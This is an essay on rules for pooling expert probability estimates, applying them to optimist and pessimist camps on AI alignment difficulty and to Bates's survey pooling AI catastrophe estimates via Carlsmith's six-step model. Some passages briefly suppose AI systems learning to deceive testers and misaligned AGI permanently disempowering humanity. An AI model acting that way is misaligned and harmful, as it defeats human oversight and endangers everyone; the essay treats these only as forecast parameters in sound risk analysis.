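Under linear pooling, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that event. To find the chance that the difficulty is above level 5, the funder can ask each camp for its probability of that and ignore the rest of the curve. Philosophers call this property *eventwise independence*. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, if there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that has this property and also returns the experts' shared opinion whenever they all agree (reported in Dietrich and List 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*).

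The practical benefit of averaging probabilities is that the answer doesn't depend on how the funder divides up the questions, as it can under geometric pooling. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts who each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Pooling each event geometrically as its own yes-or-no question gives 32.5% for each, which adds up to less than 100%. Pooling all three events together makes the total 100%, but then the answer for one event depends on how finely the funder has divided up the others. For the two camps, pooling their whole curves geometrically gives a 0.13% chance of level 8 or above. Using geometric pooling only on their answers to the yes-or-no question "is it level 8 or above?" gives 0.023%, about a sixth as much.

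Eventwise independence has drawbacks too. A funder might want to trust interpretability researchers more about interpretability and policy people more about politics, but Dietrich and List point out that each expert's weight in a linear pool has to be the same for every event. Suppose the optimists give "easy" 90% and "hard" 10%, and the pessimists the reverse. A funder who gave the optimists 80% of the weight on "easy" and the pessimists 80% of the weight on "hard" would end up with 74% for each, which adds up to 148%.

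Linear pooling can also make two questions look related when every expert thinks they are independent. Suppose both camps think that the difficulty of alignment is independent of how soon advanced AI arrives. The optimists give 10% to "hard" and 20% to "soon", so they give 2% to both together. The pessimists give 90% and 80%, so they give 72% to both together. The linear pool gives 50% to each and 37% to both together, which would be 25% if the two were independent. A funder who adopts the pool therefore believes that alignment is more likely to be hard if AI arrives soon, which both camps deny. Dietrich and List doubt that a pooling rule should always preserve this kind of independence, and here the funder may well be right. News that AI was coming soon would support the pessimists, who thought it more likely, and so give the funder a reason to take their view of the difficulty more seriously.

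Geometric pooling has a property called *external Bayesianity*. If everyone agrees how probable a finding is under each possibility, the funder reaches the same result whether the experts update before their beliefs are pooled or the funder pools first and then updates. Linear pooling lacks this property. Say both camps agree that an experimental result had a probability of 0.6 if the difficulty is above level 5 and 0.2 if it is below. If the funder pools linearly first, the pool starts at 50% for "above 5", and the result triples the odds, raising it to 75%. If the camps update first, the optimists go from 2.3% to 6.5% and the pessimists from 97.7% to 99.2%, and the linear average is only 53%. Geometric pooling gives 75% in either order.

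The reason is a line of algebra. Write $L(x)$ for the probability of the result at difficulty $x$. When both camps multiply their curves by $L$, the geometric pool becomes proportional to

$$\big(f_O(x)L(x)\big)^{1/2}\big(f_P(x)L(x)\big)^{1/2}=\big(f_O(x)f_P(x)\big)^{1/2}L(x),$$

and since the weights add up to one, $L$ comes out exactly once. Dietrich and List's worry about rules without this property is manipulation. With a linear pool, an AI company that wanted the funder to stay relaxed would publish the alarming result just before the funder collected the experts' opinions.

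### Shared evidence and private evidence

Dietrich and List think a funder can defend linear pooling as a fair way to represent all the experts, but not as a way to find the truth. To choose a rule for finding the truth, they ask whether the experts have the same information or different information.

If the experts have talked everything through and differ only in how they read the same evidence, Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling. If each has private evidence, no averaging rule will do. Suppose every member of a climate panel gives 90% to an event and each got there from separate evidence, starting from a much lower figure. Together they know more than any one of them, so the panel's probability should be above 90%. Dietrich and List propose *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the experts' curves without first taking roots:

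$$f_{\text{mult}}(x)\propto f_0(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x).$$

The extra curve $f_0$ corrects for the starting point the experts shared before they gathered their own evidence. If all $n$ experts started from the same curve $p(x)$, then $f_0$ should be $p(x)^{1-n}$, which divides out the repeated copies so that the shared evidence counts only once. Suppose ten experts have no private evidence, and each says 70% based on the shared evidence. Multiplying without the correction would give 99.98%, while multiplying with it would give 70%.

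If the two camps shared no evidence and had both started from a flat curve, multiplying their curves would give a bell curve centred on level 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That curve would put 84% of the probability between levels 4 and 6, compared with 68% under geometric pooling.

In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) consider experts who start from the same beliefs, each privately learn that some possibilities are ruled out, and then each announce their complete probabilities. They prove that geometric pooling gives exactly what a Bayesian would believe after seeing everyone's evidence, while linear pooling never does unless all the experts learned the same thing. This result at first seems to clash with Dietrich and List.

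Suppose a fault has four equally likely explanations. One expert has ruled out the fourth and splits belief evenly over the first three. Another has ruled out the second and third, and gives 50% each to the first and fourth. Neither expert has ruled out the first explanation. Geometric pooling gives it 100%, with any positive weights, because each expert's zeros act as vetoes. Linear pooling with equal weights gives it 42% and spreads the rest over explanations that one of the experts has eliminated. The veto is therefore useful when an expert knows an explanation is false, though it is alarming when the expert rules it out from confidence alone.

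In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg think passing this test supports the rule less than it appears to. Other formulas pass it too, including one that uses the harmonic mean. If the experts started from different beliefs, the method also pools those beliefs, which a funder might not want. And an expert who has announced a probability for every possible course of events has already revealed what evidence they have, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence.

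They then consider experts who report only their beliefs about an underlying quantity, as alignment experts do. Two people start with a flat belief about how often a coin lands heads. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Averaging their updated beliefs gives a curve with two peaks, but somebody who had seen all 200 tosses would have one peak, at 50%. Geometric pooling also gives one peak at 50%, but the curve is too wide, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points instead of 3.5. The rule averages the two sets of data instead of adding them up, so the curve is as wide as if there had been only 100 tosses.

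The coin example resembles the two camps, but it supports a single peak at level 5 only because both people are certain they are watching the same coin. One coin would almost never produce 70 heads in one run of 100 and 30 in the next, since that gap is more than five times what chance usually produces. Anyone who thought it even slightly possible that there were two coins, or that one observer had miscounted, would quickly come to believe it. The gap between the camps is smaller but still suspicious. If each camp's curve were an unbiased measurement of the same quantity, with a standard error of one level, the two would land at least four levels apart only about once in 200 tries. It is more likely that one camp has the wrong model.

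### What the accuracy studies tested

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula on predictions from over 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several widely used ones. The formula takes the geometric mean of the experts' *odds*. An event's odds are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so 10% is odds of one to nine. The formula then raises the mean to a power, which pushes the result away from 50%. Forecasters call this *extremizing*. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of the odds did better than the average probability or the median. For a yes-or-no question, taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as geometric pooling.

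The case for extremizing is that forecasters often differ because they have used different pieces of information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains that averaging their answers then gives a result too close to the middle. Ranjan and Gneiting's *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) proves a version of this for linear pooling. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and underconfident, so the paper recommends a correction that moves the average away from the middle.

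Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two forecasters each have an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Each forecaster says either 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. When both say 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, because two independent signals agree. The average of their forecasts is still 80%. The geometric mean of their odds also gives 80%, which is why Satopää and colleagues had to move the pooled forecast further from 50%.

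The result assumes calibrated forecasters, though, and the two camps can't both be calibrated if they disagree often. Each camp is 97.7% sure that the difficulty lies on its own side of level 5, so one of them must be badly wrong. If each were wrong on only 2.3% of questions, they could disagree like this on at most 4.6% of them. A funder who often sees such disagreements should suspect that somebody is overconfident, in which case stretching the pool would make matters worse.

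The other large comparison uses Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. A forecaster who writes as Simon M scored several pooling rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, half of which had 78 or more predictors. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
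|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of the odds scores better in both columns, but changing the weights helped about twice as much as changing the rule. Critics reply that the geometric rule may have won only because it gives more extreme answers and Metaculus users used to be underconfident. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, made each rule's answers more extreme by the amount that worked best for it, and the two rules then had the same Brier score. The geometric rule kept a small lead on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Choosing the amount with hindsight makes both rules look better than they are, and Sevilla criticized Satopää and colleagues for the same thing.

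These studies used questions about world events whose answers could be checked. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which uses a related set of 166 geopolitical questions, describes recruiting forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Seaver (1978) used general-knowledge questions and found little difference between the rules. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used geopolitical tournaments to study how much aggregation helps by reducing bias, reducing noise or gathering information. These three effects can be measured only because the tournaments had many questions and many answers.

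How hard alignment is is a single question whose answer lies on a scale, and the answer may come too late for anyone to score the experts' forecasts. According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), many people doubt that a unique event can have a probability, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on which events one groups together. A funder who takes the second view still has to say which group alignment belongs to, and wars, elections and trade deals aren't an obvious choice.

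The studies also compare the rules mostly where their results nearly agree. Sevilla ran simulations in which the experts' probabilities lay between about 10% and 90%, and the two rules usually came within three percentage points of each other. For the camps, the rules' answers about level 8 differ by a factor of about 60, and a funder can learn very little about which answer to believe from a lead of 0.006 on the Brier score.

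### Sevilla, Ord and the question of who is right

In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla recommends taking the geometric mean of the odds unless there is a reason not to. He favors this rule because of the accuracy studies, its external Bayesianity, and its sensitivity to extreme forecasts. If an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a better-informed insider says one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the average of the probabilities stays at about 5%, while the geometric rule's result falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

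Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, objected that this sensitivity can be disastrous when the funder acts on the number. He imagined a choice between a sure benefit worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The average is about 5%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so the funder should take it. The geometric rule gives about 1%, which makes it worth 5, so the funder should refuse. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the average hardly changes, but under the geometric rule the funder should refuse even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord found that crazy, since one of the two experts still thinks the gamble has a 10% chance.

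Ord didn't think averaging was always right either. In one example, one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and another gives it 0.1%. Averaging those chances gives an expected life of about 20 years, and the geometric rule gives about 100. Ord preferred to average the lifetimes the experts' estimates imply, 10 years and 1,000 years, which gives 505. In his last example, three players are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, but any average of the two estimates is still 50%.

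Ord analysed the gamble by supposing that one of the experts is right and the funder doesn't know which. Sevilla came to accept this approach for forecasts from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and he recommends averaging their probabilities. His example is a pair of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one assuming that it will grow out of today's methods and the other that it will come from emulating human brains. Only one of the assumptions can hold, so the right answer is to weight each forecast by the probability of its assumption and add the results, which is linear pooling. He kept the geometric rule for experts who have already weighed up everything they know.

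Eric Neyman has proposed choosing a pooling rule based on how forecasts are scored. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%, and the alternative to pooling is to pick one of them at random. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over picking at random is the plain average, 30%. Under the logarithmic score, it is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 25%. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.01% as very different forecasts and the Brier score barely distinguishes them, so a funder who cares about that difference has a reason to pool geometrically. Funders of alignment work do care about small probabilities of very bad outcomes, but that doesn't make the optimists' tiny estimates more trustworthy.

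### Which kind of disagreement the camps have

Dietrich and List's test favors geometric pooling when experts share their evidence, and alignment experts mostly do. Leike and Hubinger drew different conclusions from much the same models. Staff at the AI companies see some unreleased systems, but most of the arguments and results are public.

The trouble is that external Bayesianity assumes more than shared evidence. It assumes that everyone would change their mind by the same amount when new evidence arrives, and Leike and Hubinger disagree about exactly that when a model behaves well in tests. If one camp thinks a result makes an easy problem five times likelier relative to a hard one, and the other thinks it means nothing, there is no agreed update for the funder to apply to the pool. (Geometric pooling after the fact would split the difference at $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2 times.)

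The camps' assumptions also seem at least partly mutually exclusive. The upper levels of the difficulty scale assume a sharp left turn, which either happens or doesn't. Suppose both camps agreed that the difficulty would be around 7 with a sharp left turn and around 3 without one, but the optimists gave the turn a 2% probability and the pessimists 98%. Linear and geometric pooling would both give it 50%. Weighting each of the agreed curves by 50% produces the linear pool's two peaks, even if the funder used geometric pooling on the probability of the turn, and neither camp has any reason to expect level 5, which lies between them.

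However, real experts are rarely as single-minded as the invented camps. Hubinger's estimates cover several different dangers, and Anthropic declined to bet on one scenario. Sevilla would call these all-things-considered views and pool them geometrically. But hedging also weakens the case for the single peak. In the sharp left turn example, each camp gives only 2% to the other's view, yet pooling their two difficulty curves geometrically gives three low humps, at levels 3, 5 and 7, instead of one tall peak at 5.

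A funder can find out which situation it is in by asking each expert how their curve would change if they learned that there would be no sharp left turn, or that the field would get many attempts. If the camps' curves then converge, they disagree about the assumption, and the funder should average the curves across the possible assumptions. If the camps stay apart whatever they assume, they are interpreting the same evidence differently, and the geometric pool is easier to justify.

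Given what the experts have published so far, linear pooling seems the safer choice between camps. Within a camp, people share most of their assumptions, so the choice of rule hardly matters. For example, if three optimists have curves centred on 2.5, 3 and 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, both rules give a pooled curve centred on 3. Its standard deviation is 1.08 with linear pooling and 1 with geometric pooling.

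### Letting new evidence move the weights

Linear pooling failed the test of external Bayesianity because the weights stayed the same when the evidence came in. If a weight means the probability that a camp has the right picture, it ought to change like any other probability. The new weight of camp $i$ after a result $E$ is

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,P_i(E)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(E)},$$

where $P_i(E)$ is the probability that the camp gave to the result beforehand. If the pessimists gave it 0.6 and the optimists 0.2, equal weights become $0.3/0.4=0.75$ for the pessimists and $0.1/0.4=0.25$ for the optimists. A second independent result of the same kind would make them 0.9 and 0.1.

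With this change, pooling before or after updating gives the same answer. In the earlier experiment, the pessimists gave the result a probability of 0.59 and the optimists gave it 0.21, because each camp allowed a little for being wrong. The weights therefore move to 0.74 for the pessimists and 0.26 for the optimists. Averaging the camps' updated beliefs with these weights gives 75% for "above 5", the same as pooling first. With fixed weights, the average was 53%.

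The shape of the pool changes too. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the mean difficulty rises from 5 to 6, the pessimists' peak becomes three times as high as the optimists', and the chance of level 8 or above rises from 7.9% to 11.9%. After the earlier experiment, a geometric pool with fixed weights also gives a 75% chance that difficulty is above 5, but it still puts 68% of its probability between levels 4 and 6. The experiment raises its estimate of difficulty without changing how much weight each expert gets.

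All this depends on the camps expecting different results and giving their probabilities before the result is known, since people can easily explain afterwards why they weren't surprised. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very late, in which case the camps might expect similar results. If the optimists give good behaviour in an audit a probability of 0.6 and the pessimists give it 0.55, seeing good behaviour raises the optimists' weight from 0.5 to only 0.52. It would take 13 independent audits with that result to reach 0.75, and repeated audits of the same model are far from independent. The most useful experiments for setting weights are therefore those whose results the camps predict very differently, even if the results have little technical value.

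### Where the first weights come from

In the Metaculus data, counting recent forecasts more heavily helped a good deal. Recency matters here too, since a funder who used Dalrymple's estimate from before January 2026 would be pooling an opinion he had dropped. Sevilla also suggests weighting forecasters by their past accuracy. Nobody has a track record on aligning superhuman systems, but experts have made predictions about nearer things that a funder could score, such as how soon models would learn to deceive testers or how well a training method would work on the next generation. Being right about next year's models doesn't show that an expert is right about superintelligence, though, and the pessimists' main claim is that the two will be different.

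Without a usable track record, a funder could reasonably start by giving equal weight to each camp rather than each person. If the funder surveyed 30 optimists and 10 pessimists and counted everyone equally, the camps would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. That is the same shift from equal camp weights as the funder would make after seeing a result that the optimists thought three times as likely as the pessimists did, but it would mostly reflect who answered the survey. People in one camp often read the same essays, trained under the same supervisors or work in the same building, so their opinions are only partly independent.

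A standard formula from statistics gives a rough correction. If the errors of $n$ people have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30 optimists are worth 1.9 and the 10 pessimists 1.8, so the weights come out at 0.52 and 0.48. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth 7.7 and 5.3, and the weights are 0.59 and 0.41. Nobody knows the true correlation, but a funder can get a sense of it by asking the experts which arguments and results changed their minds and counting how many different ones there are.

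The first weights will be partly guesswork, so it matters how much the answer depends on them. If the pessimists' weight could reasonably be anywhere from one third to two thirds, the chance of level 8 or above ranges from 5.3% to 10.6% under linear pooling, a factor of two, and from 0.012% to 1% under geometric pooling, a factor of 80.

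## What did pooling a survey of AI risk estimates show?

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely an AI catastrophe was and pooled their answers into an estimate of 1.6%. Almost all of them had individually given a higher number. Bates reported this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund wanted to know whether its beliefs about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) were wrong. It put the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AGI at 15%, and said it would consider a change to 7% or 35% major.

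The contest ended with FTX's bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, one of them, added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) encouraging entrants to send their work to Open Philanthropy, which was planning its own contest. That contest opened in March 2023 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*) and drew 135 entries. Bates won one of its two third prizes, worth $25,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

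### Six steps and 5,000 synthetic forecasts

Bates searched two online forums for models that break the path to catastrophe into steps and put a probability on each. The search found only one, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021, and ten reviewers' own numbers for it. Carlsmith's probabilities multiplied to about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%.

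Bates reworded Carlsmith's steps to fit the fund's slightly different question, then surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people discuss AI risk. Respondents estimated the probability that each step would happen if all the earlier ones had. Of the 42 respondents, 14 called themselves experts, some only marginally.

| Step | All respondents | Experts |
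|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build at first than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
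| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six multiplied together** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| Respondents' direct estimate of the whole | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step is there because the fund asked only about AI that is out of control. The averages for the steps and for the direct estimate are geometric means of the odds. To calculate them, Bates changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, which avoids the veto that a zero has under geometric pooling. (Somebody who wrote 99.9% therefore counted as surer than somebody who wrote 100%.)

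Bates thought 18.7% was misleading because it ignores how much people disagree about each step. Bates instead used a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens when rough calculations predict many. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplies the answers. Repeating this 5,000 times gave Bates 5,000 synthetic forecasts.

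Most synthetic forecasts are low because the answers are multiplied, so a high answer cannot make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only increases it to 1.3%.

The risk was below 3% in about half of the synthetic forecasts and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, but added that a pessimist could take the same result to mean that if the risk isn't low, it is probably much higher than people expect.

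Two sensitivity analyses gave similar distributions. One used only the 14 experts. The other used the probabilities of Carlsmith and his reviewers, with their odds multiplied by 1.5 to match the fund's 15%, an adjustment that Bates called completely ad hoc. In both, 35–40% of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and the geometric mean was somewhat higher than in the main analysis. Bates also checked that the method alone doesn't produce low numbers. Varying each of Carlsmith's estimates by at most 1% and then mixing the results gave almost the same answer as Carlsmith's own.

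The 1.6% depended heavily on the extreme answers, though. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

### Where the drop to 1.6% came from

The plain average of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts is 9.7%. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of several critics of the essay who commented on Schukraft's announcement, argued that this should have been the headline figure.

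Disagreement about the steps cannot change that average. If the computer draws each answer $p_1,\dots,p_6$ independently, the average of the products is the product of the averages:

$$E[p_1p_2\cdots p_6]=E[p_1]\,E[p_2]\cdots E[p_6].$$

Multiplying the plain averages of the survey answers also gives 9.7%, without a simulation. The starting figure of 18.7% was higher because Bates averaged the odds at each step, which gives very confident answers more influence.

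The estimate falls from 18.7% to 9.7% when plain averages replace geometric ones at each step, and then to 1.6% when a geometric average replaces the plain one at the end. Multiplying the steps first and then averaging the odds favours low numbers, because the product of several probabilities is usually small.

### How mixing the answers loses the camps

Jaime Sevilla thought the choice of average was a minor fault. In his comment on the contest result, he said the core problem was treating the answers to different steps as independent. A person who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next, and picking each answer from a random respondent loses that connection.

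Suppose a pessimist answers 0.9 on each of two steps and an optimist answers 0.1 on each. The risk is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ for the pessimist and $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ for the optimist, which average 0.41. If the computer mixes their answers, it produces four equally likely forecasts, 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.25. Half of these forecasts combine the pessimist's answer on one step with the optimist's on the other, a view neither person holds.

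The difference between the two averages is the covariance, a measure of how far high answers on one step go with high answers on the other:

$$E[p_1p_2]=E[p_1]\,E[p_2]+\operatorname{Cov}(p_1,p_2)=0.25+0.16=0.41.$$

Mixing would lower the total even more for the two invented camps. The pessimists put a 97.7% probability on difficulty above level 5, and the optimists put 2.3% on it. If they disagreed as sharply about a second step, multiplying each camp's two probabilities and then averaging the results would give 48%, while averaging the camps at each step and then multiplying would still give 25%.

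The gap widens as the number of steps grows. If one person gives each of six steps a 99% chance and another gives each step 10%, their overall estimates are 94% and one in a million, which average 47%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either person gives an average of 2.6%. In the survey, the chance that all six answers in a synthetic forecast came from the same respondent, out of 42, was about one in 130 million, so the 5,000 forecasts almost certainly don't include anybody's actual view.

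When a reader asked how much this mattered, Bates multiplied each person's own answers together, without mixing answers from different people. Here are those results alongside the two-person example.

| | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, answers kept together | 41% | 17% |
| Two people, answers mixed | 25% | 13% |
| Survey, answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
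| Survey, answers mixed | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing cut the survey's plain average by nearly half, though the comparison is slightly rough because some respondents skipped questions. Bates accepted that the loss might be about 50% but didn't consider it a fatal problem when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. The correlations between steps were stronger than chance would produce, but they mostly involved the alignment step.

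The low answers were clustered, however. By Bates's count, ten people (24% of the respondents) gave at least one answer below 10%, and five of them gave 14 of the 19 such answers. Mixing answers from different respondents spread the low ones around, so at least 37% of the synthetic forecasts would be expected to contain one.

The camps in the alignment debate seem to disagree for reasons that affect several steps at once. A person who expects AI systems to become strategic very suddenly will think both that alignment is harder and that containing a misaligned system is harder. If that person turns out to be wrong about alignment, a funder should trust them less on containment. Mixing different people's answers would be right if the connection between a person's answers came from mood and not from knowledge. Someone gloomy by temperament might mark every step too high, and combining their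 answers with other people's would cancel some of that out.

### The model's chain of steps

Other readers objected to the structure of Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe occurs only if six things all happen. Some researchers think it is closer to the truth that humanity survives only if several safeguards all hold. If survival depended on six such steps and people gave the same answers about them, the same method would put the chance of *survival* at 1.6%. Bates replied that Carlsmith's was the only published model with explicit steps and numbers, and that critics should publish their own. Merging the six steps into four made very low risks less common but hardly changed the geometric mean.

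The respondents' direct estimates average 23.2%, about ten times the 2.3% obtained by multiplying each person's own answers to the six steps and averaging the results in the same way. This suggests that the chain leaves something out. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* treats the answers as consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but 18.7% is the product of the average answers to each step. Respondents may have had in mind routes to disaster that the six steps don't cover. They may also have found it hard to assume, at each step, that everything before it had already gone wrong, which would make their later answers too low.

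*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how easily that second mistake happens. The paper discusses a model with four layers of protection against AI: technical limits, a ban, alignment, and human oversight. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing after the previous ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. But people will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, oversight fails 75% of the time once alignment has failed, and the risk rises to 9.4%. If some oversight also depends on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4%.

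These numbers rely on treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial. The same assumption can push the risk down. Adding one unknown way to survive, with a 50% chance of failing, cuts the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four cuts it to 0.4%. A funder should be wary of any low figure that comes from multiplying many uncertain steps, because whoever lists the steps has a lot of control over the answer.

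### Which average to bet on

Keeping each respondent's answers together gives a pooled risk estimate of 17.3% with the arithmetic mean and 2.3% with the geometric mean of the odds. Sevilla favors the geometric mean, citing its record in forecasting. He also noted that one alarmed expert in ten can keep the arithmetic mean high whatever the other nine think.

The plain average is easier to defend for bets and budgets, as Ord's gamble example showed. A funder who used 1.6% where 9.7% was right would value preventing a catastrophe at a sixth of its proper value and turn down grants that were worth making. Bates conceded that the plain average had a plausible defence and only weakly preferred the geometric one, but thought that any single number left out the important part, the spread. For the pair with totals of 94% and one in a million, Bates preferred the geometric figure of 0.4% to the 47%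 average, because replacing one in a million with 1% would barely change the average. But the difference between one in a million and 1% hardly matters to a funder while there is an even chance that the risk is 94%.

The plain average has a weakness when people are guessing wildly. Critics give the example of a cosmologist who has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that somebody will switch off, and so spreads belief evenly over every power of ten from $10^{-100}$ to 1. The median is $10^{-50}$, but the average is 0.43%, or one in 230. Almost all of the average comes from the top few powers of ten, and it would be ten times higher if the range had started at $10^{-10}$. A funder who relies on an average should check that the experts with the highest estimates have arguments for them, but the survey respondents gave only numbers and a few comments.

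### Does a spread of risks help a funder?

The Fermi paradox paper works because a large average number of alien civilisations is compatible with a good chance that there are none. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and zero, the average would be five billion and the sky would still be empty half the time. Ted Sanders, another entrant in the contest, objected in the comments that a catastrophe is different. The quantity of interest is already a probability, so averaging over possible worlds just gives another probability. (He softened his criticism after rereading the essay and seeing that the spread came from different people's forecasts.)

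Bates wanted funders to use the spread to prepare one strategy for a high-risk world, where it might be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI, and another for a low-risk world, where it might be enough to treat AGI the way governments treat natural pandemics. Above all, Bates wanted them to spend more on finding out which world they are in. Bates compared this to a house whose yearly risk of fire averages 10% because a bad electrician may have done the wiring. The risk is 50% if the wiring is bad and 1% otherwise, so the owner should find out who did it before deciding whether to sell.

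The essay identifies containment, the fifth step in the table, as the step that best separates safe worlds (risk below 3%) from dangerous ones (above 35%). If the probability that people could contain a misaligned AGI is at least about 60%, the world is very likely safe. The version that Open Philanthropy hosts is inconsistent, because in its summary the step that best separates them is whether alignment turns out to be easy.

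Research of this kind is worth more if the respondents form camps, a case the mixing leaves out, because learning about one step then changes the funder's risk estimate more. Suppose the two people in the earlier example are equally credible, and research shows that the pessimist was right about the first step. The risk becomes $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ with independent answers, and 0.81 if one of them is right about every step. If the research favours the optimist instead, the risk is 0.05 with independent answers and 0.01 with camps.

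Whether the spread is evidence about the value of grants depends on what causes it. Someone could describe a process that produces a disaster 10% of the time as an even chance of a 1% risk or a 19% risk, or as a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. In the second description the outcome is nearly settled either way, so it seems a grant can do little unless it can affect which of the two risks people face.

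If three quarters of respondents thought it almost certain that aligned AGI would be much harder to build, and a quarter thought it almost certain that it wouldn't, the survey can't show whether they disagree about a fact of nature or about whether careless developers will be able to build AGI at all, which a grant for policy work could change. The steps about incentives, deliberate misuse and dangerous inputs also depend partly on what people choose to do. The difficulty scale used for the two camps is more useful here because it describes only how much work alignment needs. A grant can increase the work people do, but it can't change how much is needed.

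### What the judges and the form left out

Schukraft said that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. When asked how much the entries had changed minds at Open Philanthropy, Schukraft said that collectively they hadn't moved the judges' views very much. The contest had asked for the best challenges to those views, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of AI risk than the judges.

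The survey asked for one number per question. Bates deliberately left out the option of giving a whole distribution because the simulation would produce one. Some respondents said that their beliefs had two peaks and that no single number could express them. No later survey appears to have asked alignment researchers for their full distributions over difficulty, so a funder can't tell an expert who is fairly sure of level 5 from one who is torn between levels 3 and 7.

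## Does the choice of pooling rule change which grants look best?

To rank grants, a funder who has each camp's full distribution must still estimate how much good each grant would do at each level of difficulty. If both camps agree on those estimates and disagree only about how hard alignment is, the choice of pooling rule can change which grant looks best, but mainly when some grants do a lot of good at a few levels of difficulty and little at the others.

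### Averaging the camps' valuations

Write $v(x)$ for the good a grant does if the difficulty is $x$, and $E_i[v]$ for the value that camp $i$ expects from it. Under linear pooling, the grant's expected value is

$$\begin{aligned}E_{\text{lin}}[v]&=\int v(x)\sum_i w_i f_i(x)\,dx\\&=\sum_i w_i\int v(x)f_i(x)\,dx=\sum_i w_i\,E_i[v].\end{aligned}$$

Under the linear pool, a grant's value is the weighted average of the values the camps give it. The two peaks at levels 3 and 7 matter only if the grant does more good, or less, at those levels than elsewhere. If a grant's value falls steadily from 1 at level 0 to 0 at level 10, the optimists value it at 0.7 and the pessimists at 0.3, so its pooled value is 0.5. A funder whose beliefs had a single peak at level 5 would also value it at 0.5.

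The identity means that a funder who pools linearly can ask each camp what a grant is worth and average the answers, without using the curves. It also means that if every camp prefers one grant to another, that grant ranks higher under the linear pool.

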